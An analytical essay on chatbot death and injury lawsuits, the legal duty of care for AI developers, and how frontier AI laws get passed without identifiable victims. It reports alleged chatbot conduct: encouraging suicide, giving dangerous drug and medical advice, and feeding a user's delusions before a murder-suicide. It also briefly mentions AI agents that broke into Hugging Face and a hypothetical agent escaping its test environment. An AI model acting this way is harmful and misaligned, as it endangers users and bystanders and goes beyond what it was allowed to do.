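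Some senators have considered going back to something like SB 1047. In September they were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which they called a "duty of care", according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). An official could enforce such a duty without an injury, a deception or an imminent catastrophe, but someone would first have to decide which steps are reasonable for a frontier developer.

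## Whether chatbot death suits can create a general duty of care

American judges can create a duty of reasonable care without an act of Congress. They created most such duties while deciding who should pay for particular injuries, and families suing over deaths linked to chatbots are now asking them to do the same for chatbot companies. If a court holds that a company owes reasonable care to a teenager who confides in its chatbot, a later court might hold that the company owes the same care to everyone its models endanger.

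### Two kinds of claim

To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it by acting carelessly, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Juries usually decide whether the defendant was careless, but judges decide whether it owed a duty, and they can dismiss a case on that ground before either side presents evidence.

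A product-defect claim doesn't require carelessness in the same way. The plaintiff must show that the product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, and that this caused the injury. Under one common test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Adam Raine's parents make this argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal.

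Families usually plead product liability and negligence on the same facts. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old, died in May 2025 after combining alcohol with Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports his parents' account that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs but, after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, discussed doses as a doctor would and suggested Xanax for his nausea. The product claim is that the design was flawed and sold without a proper warning, and the negligence claim is that OpenAI carelessly hurried the model out without the safety tests it needed.

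His parents also cite AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. Their complaint overstates the law when it says that if plaintiffs prove an AI product harmed them, "defendants will be liable for that harm", because the parents must still prove a defect or carelessness.

### What the judge decided in Garcia

The fullest ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead. This was another early ruling that took the plaintiff's allegations as true, and the case never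 went to trial.

The company argued that it owed Sewell no duty because it had no special relationship with him. Florida law ordinarily imposes no duty to prevent a suicide unless the defendant has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control over an app as custody. But she found a duty under a 1992 case about a man whose digging machine hit a power company's buried cable. In that case, Florida's Supreme Court said that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". Conway held that releasing Character.AI had created such a risk and that the defendants could control it.

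Taken literally, that sentence about the cable would also cover a developer whose model helps a stranger start an epidemic. The requirement of control might limit how far it applies to open models, though a court could find that the developer controlled the decision to release. Conway also relied on Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew about the danger, and her discussion of duty takes up barely two pages. Eric Goldman, a law professor who thinks she got most of the case wrong, expected the defendants to contest duty again once there was evidence (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

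Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so on the product claim Conway separated the app from what its characters said. She held that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing the characters' words. He has a point about the mannerisms, which consist of words. The lack of age checks is easier to separate, but Goldman argues that it can't be a defect because the First Amendment forbids governments from requiring age checks online. The Supreme Court has since upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic sites, which weakens his argument at least for sexual material.

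The ruling on Google may matter more to frontier developers. Conway let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had aided and abetted the harm. She distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Islamic State case, because Twitter offered the terrorists the same service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character.AI's needs. Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its model could now face strict liability for whatever they build. But Garcia's allegations against Google were unusually specific. She alleged that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology at Google, and that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot of theirs on safety grounds. A developer that sells standard access to thousands of businesses seems closer to Twitter's position.

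No higher court reviewed any of this. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, but the terms were not immediately available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October, and mentions poor revenue as well as the lawsuits. Disney was to buy some of the company's assets for $20 million, according to an AI-assisted article from the radio station Talk 650 KSTE (2026, *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million*). If that figure is right, the sale would cover a fiftieth of the usual $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

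### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI has defended itself against the Raines mainly on causation. In November 2025 it told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). This defence could succeed even if OpenAI owed Adam a duty and breached it, so a jury verdict for OpenAI on causation would not change the law on duty.

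In February 2026, a California court assigned the Raine case and others like it to a single San Francisco judge. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at twelve. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers how the litigation will be managed and does not decide whether anyone owed a duty. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several families, announced three more suits that it expects to be added to the coordinated cases. One concerns the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15. The plaintiffs in the other two survived what they call AI-induced psychosis.

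Newer suits also involve harms other than suicide. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI was sued by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy who had died that February. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to cut her medication, hide the plan from her doctors and dismiss worrying symptoms, according to a New York Times report relayed by Business Standard (2026). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued in July over advice that he says kept him from seeking care before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism.

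In one respect, these medical cases are closer to catastrophic misuse than the suicide cases are. The Wans allege that the model gave dangerous information to someone who acted on it, which could also happen when a user asks for help with a pathogen. The emotional hold a chatbot can have on a child has no obvious counterpart in such a request. But Wan was herself the person harmed, and the company could have seen from her conversations that she was ill.

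State attorneys general can sue without representing a grieving family. Florida is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). Its attorney general had earlier opened a criminal investigation (Faegre Drinker, *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments*, 2026). Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for allegedly letting its bots pose as real doctors (Scripps News, *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice*). A court could agree with Pennsylvania that this was deceptive without deciding whether the company owed its users reasonable care, so a state may win this kind of case and add nothing to negligence law.

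| Case | Who was hurt or threatened | Where it stands | What a judge has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | A user aged 14 | Settled, January 2026 | The allegations, if true, establish a duty and a product |
| *Raine* and the coordinated cases | Mostly users | Pending in San Francisco | One judge should handle them together |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg | A user who killed his mother and himself | Pending in federal court | It may continue beside the state suit over his mother's death |
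| Florida State University shooting | People a user shot | OpenAI has asked for dismissal | No ruling reported |
| Anonymous woman's suit | A person who feared a user | Early order, April 2026 | The user's account stays blocked |
| *Wan* | A user aged 31 | Filed October 2026 | No ruling reported |
| Florida and Pennsylvania | The public | Filed in 2026 | No ruling reported |

### Free speech and Section 230

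A company with a good First Amendment defence doesn't need to show that it owed no duty of care. Character.AI's lawyers argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says a large body of precedent supports them. The lawyers relied on users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

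She didn't hold that the chatbot's output was not speech, and her qualification left room for the defendants to try again later. Critics thought even this was a mistake. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the ruling "misses the mark", and Goldman considers it obvious that words strung together are speech, whoever the speaker is. They are probably right, but that doesn't mean the company should win, since the law already holds people liable for some speech, such as a doctor's negligent advice or a fraudulent sales pitch.

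The nearest precedent for a suit over an AI's help with a biological weapon is a 1997 federal appeals court decision about a manual for contract killers. A reader had followed the manual and murdered three people, and the court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from the families' suit. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, which no AI developer would concede.

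Section 230 protects chatbot developers less than social media companies, because it covers what other people post and a chatbot composes its own answers. A developer can still argue that the answers derive from other people's writing or from the user's prompts. No appeals court appears to have decided the question, and the defendants in *Garcia* argued mainly about free speech and whether the chatbot is a product.

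Older lawsuits against social media platforms suggest how far claims can get when Section 230 and the First Amendment do apply. In *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, a federal judge in the Northern District of California let school districts bring negligence claims against the platforms, but said these two defences imposed "a fairly significant limitation" on them. In 2023, a California state judge held that social media platforms weren't products, but still let a negligence claim proceed. Families suing over chatbot deaths in California could therefore keep a negligence claim even if the court decides that a chatbot isn't a product.

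### From one ruling to a general duty

A jury verdict for the Raines would settle only what OpenAI owes one family. Another judge in the same courthouse could rule the other way, because a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. Conway's order has even less force. As a federal judge, she was predicting how Florida's courts would interpret Florida law, and those courts are free to disagree.

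A binding rule has to come from an appeals court, and cases tend to end before they reach one. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The defendant usually has to go through the exchange of evidence and a trial first. Most companies would rather settle than face a jury when the main evidence is a dead child's chat history. California's rules are a little more flexible because its appeals courts can choose to review an important question early.

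Social media litigation shows how slowly lawsuits can create a general duty of care. The Moody's report *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* counts more than 2,700 suits over the design of social media and gaming platforms. CNA's *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial* (2026) reported in June that YouTube had confidentially settled with a 15-year-old, three months after what CNA called an "unprecedented verdict" in a similar case. Thousands of plaintiffs can put heavy financial pressure on an industry without getting a rule from any state's highest court.

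An appeals court that did reach the question could also answer it narrowly. It might hold that a company owes reasonable care to a user who has told its chatbot that he is suicidal, or to children it knows are using the product. Judges like narrow holdings because they can't foresee every later case. Such a holding would help the next bereaved family a good deal, but a developer's lawyers could easily distinguish it from a case about a virus. Even a broad holding would apply only in that state, since each state makes its own injury law.

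### When the victim is a stranger

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Section 7 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* says that a person "ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care" when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. The defendant does not have to know the victim, so a driver owes care to every pedestrian, and a developer would ordinarily owe it to everyone its model could physically injure. Courts may exempt a whole class of cases, but they are supposed to state the policy that justifies the exemption.

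On this view, a general duty of care already exists, and plaintiffs in the chatbot suits only have to persuade courts not to carve out an exception. Ramakrishnan reads the law in roughly the same way. The duty is harder to apply when an attacker uses a developer's model to harm someone, because American courts are much less willing to hold one person liable for another's crime.

The best-known case that does so is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could have identified her. The patient later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court based this duty on the special relationship between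 therapist and patient.

Four years later the same court limited this duty. A county had released a young offender who had said that, if released, he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had made a general threat against an unspecified victim. The ruling made the distinction between identifiable and statistical victims part of negligence law, but not every state follows it. Washington's Supreme Court held in 2016 that a psychiatrist's duty could extend to anyone a patient might foreseeably hurt, whether or not the patient had named them.

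Two suits against OpenAI raise this question. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing in state court and his in federal court. On April 13, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the federal suit as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes his reasoning that whether the model encouraged harm to others "is not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) adds that federal judges may defer to a state case only in exceptional circumstances, so the ruling was procedural. It still suggests that a duty to Soelberg wouldn't automatically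 protect Adams. Adams is close to a *Tarasoff* victim, because her son had allegedly been discussing her with the chatbot.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman in the April 2025 Florida State University shooting planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If a court rejects that argument, the decision will be more relevant to catastrophic misuse than any of the suicide cases, because the people shot were strangers to both the ChatGPT user and the company.

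The large number of victims in a catastrophe could make a court less willing to recognise a duty of care. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a man caught Covid at work, allegedly because his employer ignored health rules, and infected his wife, who became severely ill. California's Supreme Court agreed that her infection was foreseeable but refused to recognise a duty, because it would have exposed almost every employer in the state to suits from an enormous number of people. A developer sued over an AI-assisted epidemic would surely cite this case. The plaintiffs could answer that a rule for the handful of frontier developers wouldn't burden the whole economy. That is a good answer, but the court would have to accept that the same kind of harm, passed on in the same way, deserves different treatment.

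### What does not carry over

A negligence suit still requires an injury, however dangerous the defendant's carelessness was. In federal court, the Constitution also requires a plaintiff to have "standing", which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law that they thought would lead the government to intercept their conversations. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending". They had spent money on protecting their communications, but the Court said that people can't create standing by paying to avoid a hypothetical danger.

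*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied similar reasoning to damages. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. It had sent false reports about 1,853 of them to outside businesses, and those people could sue over the reports. The other 6,332 had only faced a risk that someone would see theirs, which wasn't enough for damages. The Court was more open to suits seeking an injunction against a risk that is imminent and substantial. An Ohio resident who sued an AI lab because its next model might help start a pandemic would struggle to meet either test.

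State courts can be more generous to plaintiffs, and the nonprofits suing five AI companies in California hope they will be. Some states also let healthy people recover the cost of medical tests after a company has exposed them to poison. California allowed this in 1993 for people whose wells were contaminated with toxic waste from a tyre factory. But those plaintiffs differed from the general public because they had drunk the water, whereas a model that could help a terrorist exposes everyone equally.

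A threatened person who can be named gets help much faster. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered that the account stay blocked and that OpenAI hand over his chat logs. Her lawyer said this took less than one business day. So a court can act before an injury if someone can come forward as the person in danger and identify the user she fears.

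Causation gets harder too. Plaintiffs must usually show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not made the difference. Suppose an attacker would succeed with probability a without the model and probability b with it. If the attack succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is

(b − a) / b,

which is more than one half only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chances. A model that raised them from 2% to 3% would fail the test, because the answer is one third. Yet if the attack would kill 100,000 people, that extra percentage point means 1,000 expected deaths. Courts have used this doubling test in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. Chat logs might show more directly what the attacker learned from the model, and some courts ask only whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, so the plaintiffs wouldn't always lose. But a moderate uplift spread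 across many would-be attackers, which is a serious danger to the public, is exactly what this part of negligence law tends to miss.

### What may carry over

The families' lawyers can demand internal documents, which may reveal how a company decides that a model is ready. Google had refused to release its early chatbot, and Conway found that enough, at that stage, to infer that Google knew Character.AI was dangerous. Records of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o before launch might show whether managers overrule safety staff, which is useful to know for any kind of danger. But courts often keep such documents confidential, settlements can stop the process early, and parents suing over a suicide have no reason to ask for the company's bioweapons test results.

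Companies' own safety documents could also help define reasonable care. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, alleges that OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, so that ChatGPT would engage in discussions of self-harm (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). Courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what care was possible, but they do not treat every departure from those rules as negligence. If a jury uses the Model Spec as evidence in this way, a later jury could do the same with a frontier AI framework.

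SB 53 may strengthen that argument, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can count as carelessness. Garcia based such a claim on a Florida law against sexual exhibitions to minors, and Conway let it proceed. The doctrine normally covers only the kind of people the statute was meant to protect and the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Breaking a framework about catastrophic risk therefore probably wouldn't support a claim by a family like the Raines, but it might support one by the survivors of a catastrophe.

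The argument that an AI system is a product could extend more easily to loss of control than to uplift. Under Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas, advice about pathogens counts as ideas. In a 1991 case, two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The federal appeals court for California and its neighbours held that the book's contents were not a product, but remarked that software might be one if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and damages a hospital's computers fits that remark fairly well, since the complaint would be about what it did rather than what it said. In an uplift case, plaintiffs would have to describe the defect as a missing safeguard, much as Garcia complained about the missing age check.

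Strict product liability also covers bystanders. Florida's Supreme Court extended it to them in 1976, and Conway cited that case when she described how the law develops. If courts in other states come to treat AI systems as products, a stranger injured by a defective agent wouldn't have to prove a relationship with its developer. This seems to be the most valuable precedent the chatbot suits could set for larger harms, though a court could apply it only after a stranger had been hurt.

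### A duty made by Congress

The AI LEAD Act would settle some of these questions. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, after hearing from parents whose children had died. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General sue developers in federal court. Developers could be liable for failing to take reasonable care in design, failing to give adequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. States could keep stronger rules.

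A statute like this has clear advantages over waiting for an appeal. It would apply in all fifty states, companies couldn't avoid it by settling the first few cases, and courts would no longer have to decide whether software counts as a product. Companies could still raise a First Amendment defence, because Congress can't remove it by statute. Public Knowledge's worry about small developers of open models would become more pressing, since a national rule would expose them to liability in every state.

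For catastrophic risk, the bill's main benefit would be a firmer basis for suing a developer whose product injures strangers. But the developer would be liable only for harm that its failure caused, so plaintiffs would still have to show an injury and would face most of the same difficulty in proving causation. The bill also wouldn't provide the punitive damages for uncompensated danger that Weil wants. By contrast, SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, like the one senators debated in September, would have applied before anyone was hurt.

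## Whether a risk needs identifiable victims to get a law

Congress could create a duty of care that applies before anyone gets hurt, but someone has to persuade it to, and the people such a law would save don't know that it would save them. Adam Raine's mother could bring his photograph to a bill signing, but an epidemic that hasn't started has no victims whose families could do the same. If legislators act only when injured people or their families push them, laws on frontier AI will come only after the first catastrophe.

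Identifiable victims can't be the only route to a law, because California and New York both passed frontier AI laws in 2025 without any. Other people must sometimes fill the victims' role in getting a law passed, and who they are probably affects what kind of law it is.

### Why the people at risk don't organise

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. Everyone benefits from a good law, including people who did nothing to get it passed, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. If a law is worth V to the whole group, a member who receives a fraction F of that benefit gains from paying the full cost C of a campaign only if

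F × V > C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a frontier law would save Americans $1 billion a year in expected losses and cost five developers $100 million a year in total, and that either side could win by spending $10 million on lobbying. The benefit is about $3 a year for each of roughly 340 million people, so no member of the public has a financial reason to fund the campaign. But each developer would save $20 million a year if the law were defeated, so any one of them would gain even by paying for all the lobbying. The law would therefore fail, even though its benefits are ten times its costs.

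Olson's argument doesn't explain why bereaved parents campaign for new laws. A law can't give them back their child, so in his terms they have almost nothing to gain. They campaign out of grief or anger, or to spare other families. Victims and their families are politically valuable partly because they do work that a calculating person would leave to others. But people who haven't lost anyone can also have strong non-financial reasons to campaign, and a few rich donors can pay for a campaign that millions of people would each leave to others.

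The political scientist James Q. Wilson was less pessimistic than Olson. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The table lists an AI proposal for each of his four categories.

| | A few people benefit a lot | Many people benefit a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay a lot** | Interest-group politics: artists against developers over training data | Entrepreneurial politics: safety duties for frontier developers |
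| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics: preempting state frontier laws with no federal rules to replace them | Majoritarian politics: public money for AI safety research |

Frontier AI laws are the hardest kind to pass, because a few rich companies bear the cost and the beneficiaries barely notice their gain. Chatbot laws are easier to pass because the bereaved families care as much as the companies do. Wilson thought the hardest kind could still pass if a "policy entrepreneur" roused the public, often by exposing a scandal. His best-known example is Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s. Tens of thousands of Americans were dying on the roads every year, and Congress had done little about it. Then General Motors admitted that it had hired detectives to investigate Nader, which shocked people in a way the deaths had not, and Congress passed a car safety law within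 months.

Opponents of frontier law can answer that everyone would be worse off if American developers fell behind China's. Many voters seem open to this argument. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most think the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Most also worry that AI models will harm people on their own, and very few want to stop AI completely.

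### Whether a known victim changes what people do

Psychologists explain the power of victims differently, saying that people care more about a particular person than about a number. In 1987 strangers sent more than $700,000 to the family of "Baby Jessica", a child trapped in a Texas well. But a real case like hers comes with a name, an age and a dramatic rescue, any of which might have moved people to give.

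Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to remove those details. In a laboratory, they gave students $10 each, and some then lost it by drawing a card. Students who kept their money could share it with one who hadn't. Half the groups drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and half drew it just afterwards. No one learned who the partner was. In a second experiment, people in Pittsburgh could donate up to $5 towards a house for one of four poor families. Some read that the charity had already chosen the family, others that it would choose later.

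*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) used a stronger contrast. Some people read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture, while others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans.

| Experiment | People in it | Most they could give | Average gift, victim not identified | Average gift, victim identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory game | 76 | $10 | $2.12 | $3.42 |
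| House for a family | 234 | $5 | $2.33 | $2.93 |
| Rokia, first study | 121 | $5 | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Rokia, later study | 159 | $5 | $1.14 | $2.38 |

The first Rokia study also gave some participants a short lesson on how people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Among those who read the lesson, the average gift for Rokia fell to $1.36, while the average gift in response to statistics barely changed, at $1.26. In the later study, showing the statistics alongside Rokia's story cut the average gift to $1.43. If this holds in politics, a campaigner who puts a dead teenager's story next to an estimate of pandemic deaths will make the story less moving without making the estimate more so.

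The identifiable victim effect may not hold. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that identifying the victim explained about a quarter of one percent of the differences in how much people helped. The largest study they included, with 12,802 participants, found almost no effect. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed the same results, found signs that journals had favoured positive findings, and put the average at 0.002. It also repeated the Rokia research with hypothetical donations and found no effect. People may behave differently with real money, but the new result is consistent with the larger studies.

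The original comparison had problems as well. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that Rokia's version had a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her, while the other version was a list of facts with no picture. They tried to separate these differences in two experiments with about 2,000 people in total, and found no significant gap between one victim and many. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate. The evidence isn't all negative. *Helping one or helping many?* pooled 95 samples and reported that people help less as the number of victims grows, though this finding is about the number of victims rather than whether they can be identified.

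Almost all of this research concerns donations rather than laws, and the few studies of policy sometimes find the opposite. Hart and colleagues describe work by Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing one poor person, perhaps because viewers blamed that person for being poor. OpenAI's defence that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT could lead people to blame him in a similar way, whereas an estimate of pandemic deaths gives them no particular victim to blame.

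The laboratory evidence gives little reason to think that legislators need an identifiable victim before they will act. Families like the Raines probably matter mainly because they testify, sue and keep calling, which most people will avoid doing, according to Olson's theory.

### What voters reward

Politicians also want credit for what they do, and they get little for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with county results in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

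Voters may be acting reasonably, because they can see relief arrive but can't easily tell whether the government needed to spend money on preparation. A governor whose frontier AI law stopped a biological attack would likewise struggle to get credit, because no one would know there had been an attack to stop.

The comparison with AI is limited because disaster relief gives people money, while a frontier AI law mostly costs a few companies money. If voters dislike those companies, a politician can gain from regulating them whether or not anyone values the prevention.

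### How earlier laws got passed

Congress has passed some safety laws only after people died. In 1937, the Tennessee drug company S. E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the mixture for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

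FDA officials, women's organisations and Senator Royal Copeland had been pushing for a new drug law since 1933, before the deaths, but manufacturers had held it up. It took 100 deaths to get the bill moving. The deaths also made it stronger, because earlier versions had not required proof of safety before sale. Congress could have banned one solvent, but it wrote an ex ante rule that protected people from drugs nobody had yet invented, which is much what supporters of frontier law hope for.

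Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, although no accident at an American reactor had killed members of the public. The demand for the law came from electric utilities and reactor manufacturers, which were reluctant to build nuclear plants if one accident could ruin them. Insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor, while a government study that year put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Congress promised up to $500 million of public money and capped liability at the combined $560 million, or 8% of the property damage in the study. The Act also gave an expert committee on reactor safety a permanent role in reviewing licence applications, but the Act's main purpose was to reduce the industry's financial risk to a level it could accept. It is a good example of client politics, and a reason to look closely at AI bills that developers draft.

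Security officials played a larger part in getting a law passed in 1996. The year before, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists, had ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. The supplier became suspicious when Harris phoned to complain about the delay. He had hurt no one, and possessing the bacteria wasn't a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order. Law-enforcement and public-health officials told Congress about this gap in the law, and Congress directed the government to control transfers of the most dangerous pathogens.

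This is the best precedent for a law on biological uplift, because a near miss and a few officials were enough. Even so, Congress put the controls in a broad anti-terrorism act that it passed after the Oklahoma City bombing had killed 168 people and a sect in Japan had attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, both in 1995. The near miss also produced only a narrow rule, which covered people who shipped or received pathogens but not those who already had them. It took the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, for Congress to extend the rules to possession. The lesser federal offence of possessing an agent that no peaceful purpose justifies also dates from autumn 2001.

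A law against a harm that has had no victims can also be easier to lose. In 2006 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security set security standards for chemical plants that terrorists might attack. No terrorist had attacked an American plant, but officials and several senators had worried about an attack since September 11, and much of the chemical industry supported a federal standard. By 2023 the programme covered more than 3,000 sites. That July the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. Although almost everyone in Congress favoured it, hardly anyone outside Congress cared enough to put pressure on a single senator who objected.

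These cases are too few to establish a rule, and bills that failed for lack of victims are harder to find than laws that passed. Still, the cases suggest that officials or companies can get a law passed without identifiable victims, though such a law may be narrow, favourable to industry or poorly defended later.

### What the Hugging Face breach did in Congress

The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, yet Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). They had drafted it before the attack became public. The FRONTIER Act also grew out of a draft that its sponsors had published in June. As in 1937, legislators already had a bill, and an incident gave them a reason to bring it forward.

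Other proposals respond more directly to the breach. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents and one that would create security standards for organisations that use them. Harm-specific law usually develops this way, though here the harm was small and the victim was a company. These bills are useful for loss of control but do nothing about pathogens, and a near miss in one field may lead only to more rules for that field.

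None of these bills had become law by late November. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended on January 3. The drug law came about eight months after the first deaths, and an equally fast response to the near miss at Hugging Face would come in March 2027, so it's too early to say that the near miss has failed to lead to a law.

The people behind those bills have gained power since July, which matters a lot in Wilson's theory. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on November 18, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January. But some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction, and President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down,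 can veto whatever Congress passes.

### What worried voters in November

Public concern may create pressure for an AI law even without identifiable victims, but an NBC exit poll suggests that this pressure is limited. In the poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, including 23% who called the issue crucial. That 56% was the lowest figure for the five issues listed, far below government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

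Reports also differ on whether the question behind the figure covered both AI and data centres, as some outlets say, or data centres alone, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Either way, the figure can't show how many voters were thinking about catastrophe.

Few people seem to oppose data centres because they fear losing control of AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having one built in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry, and only some of them can have meant anything like loss of control.

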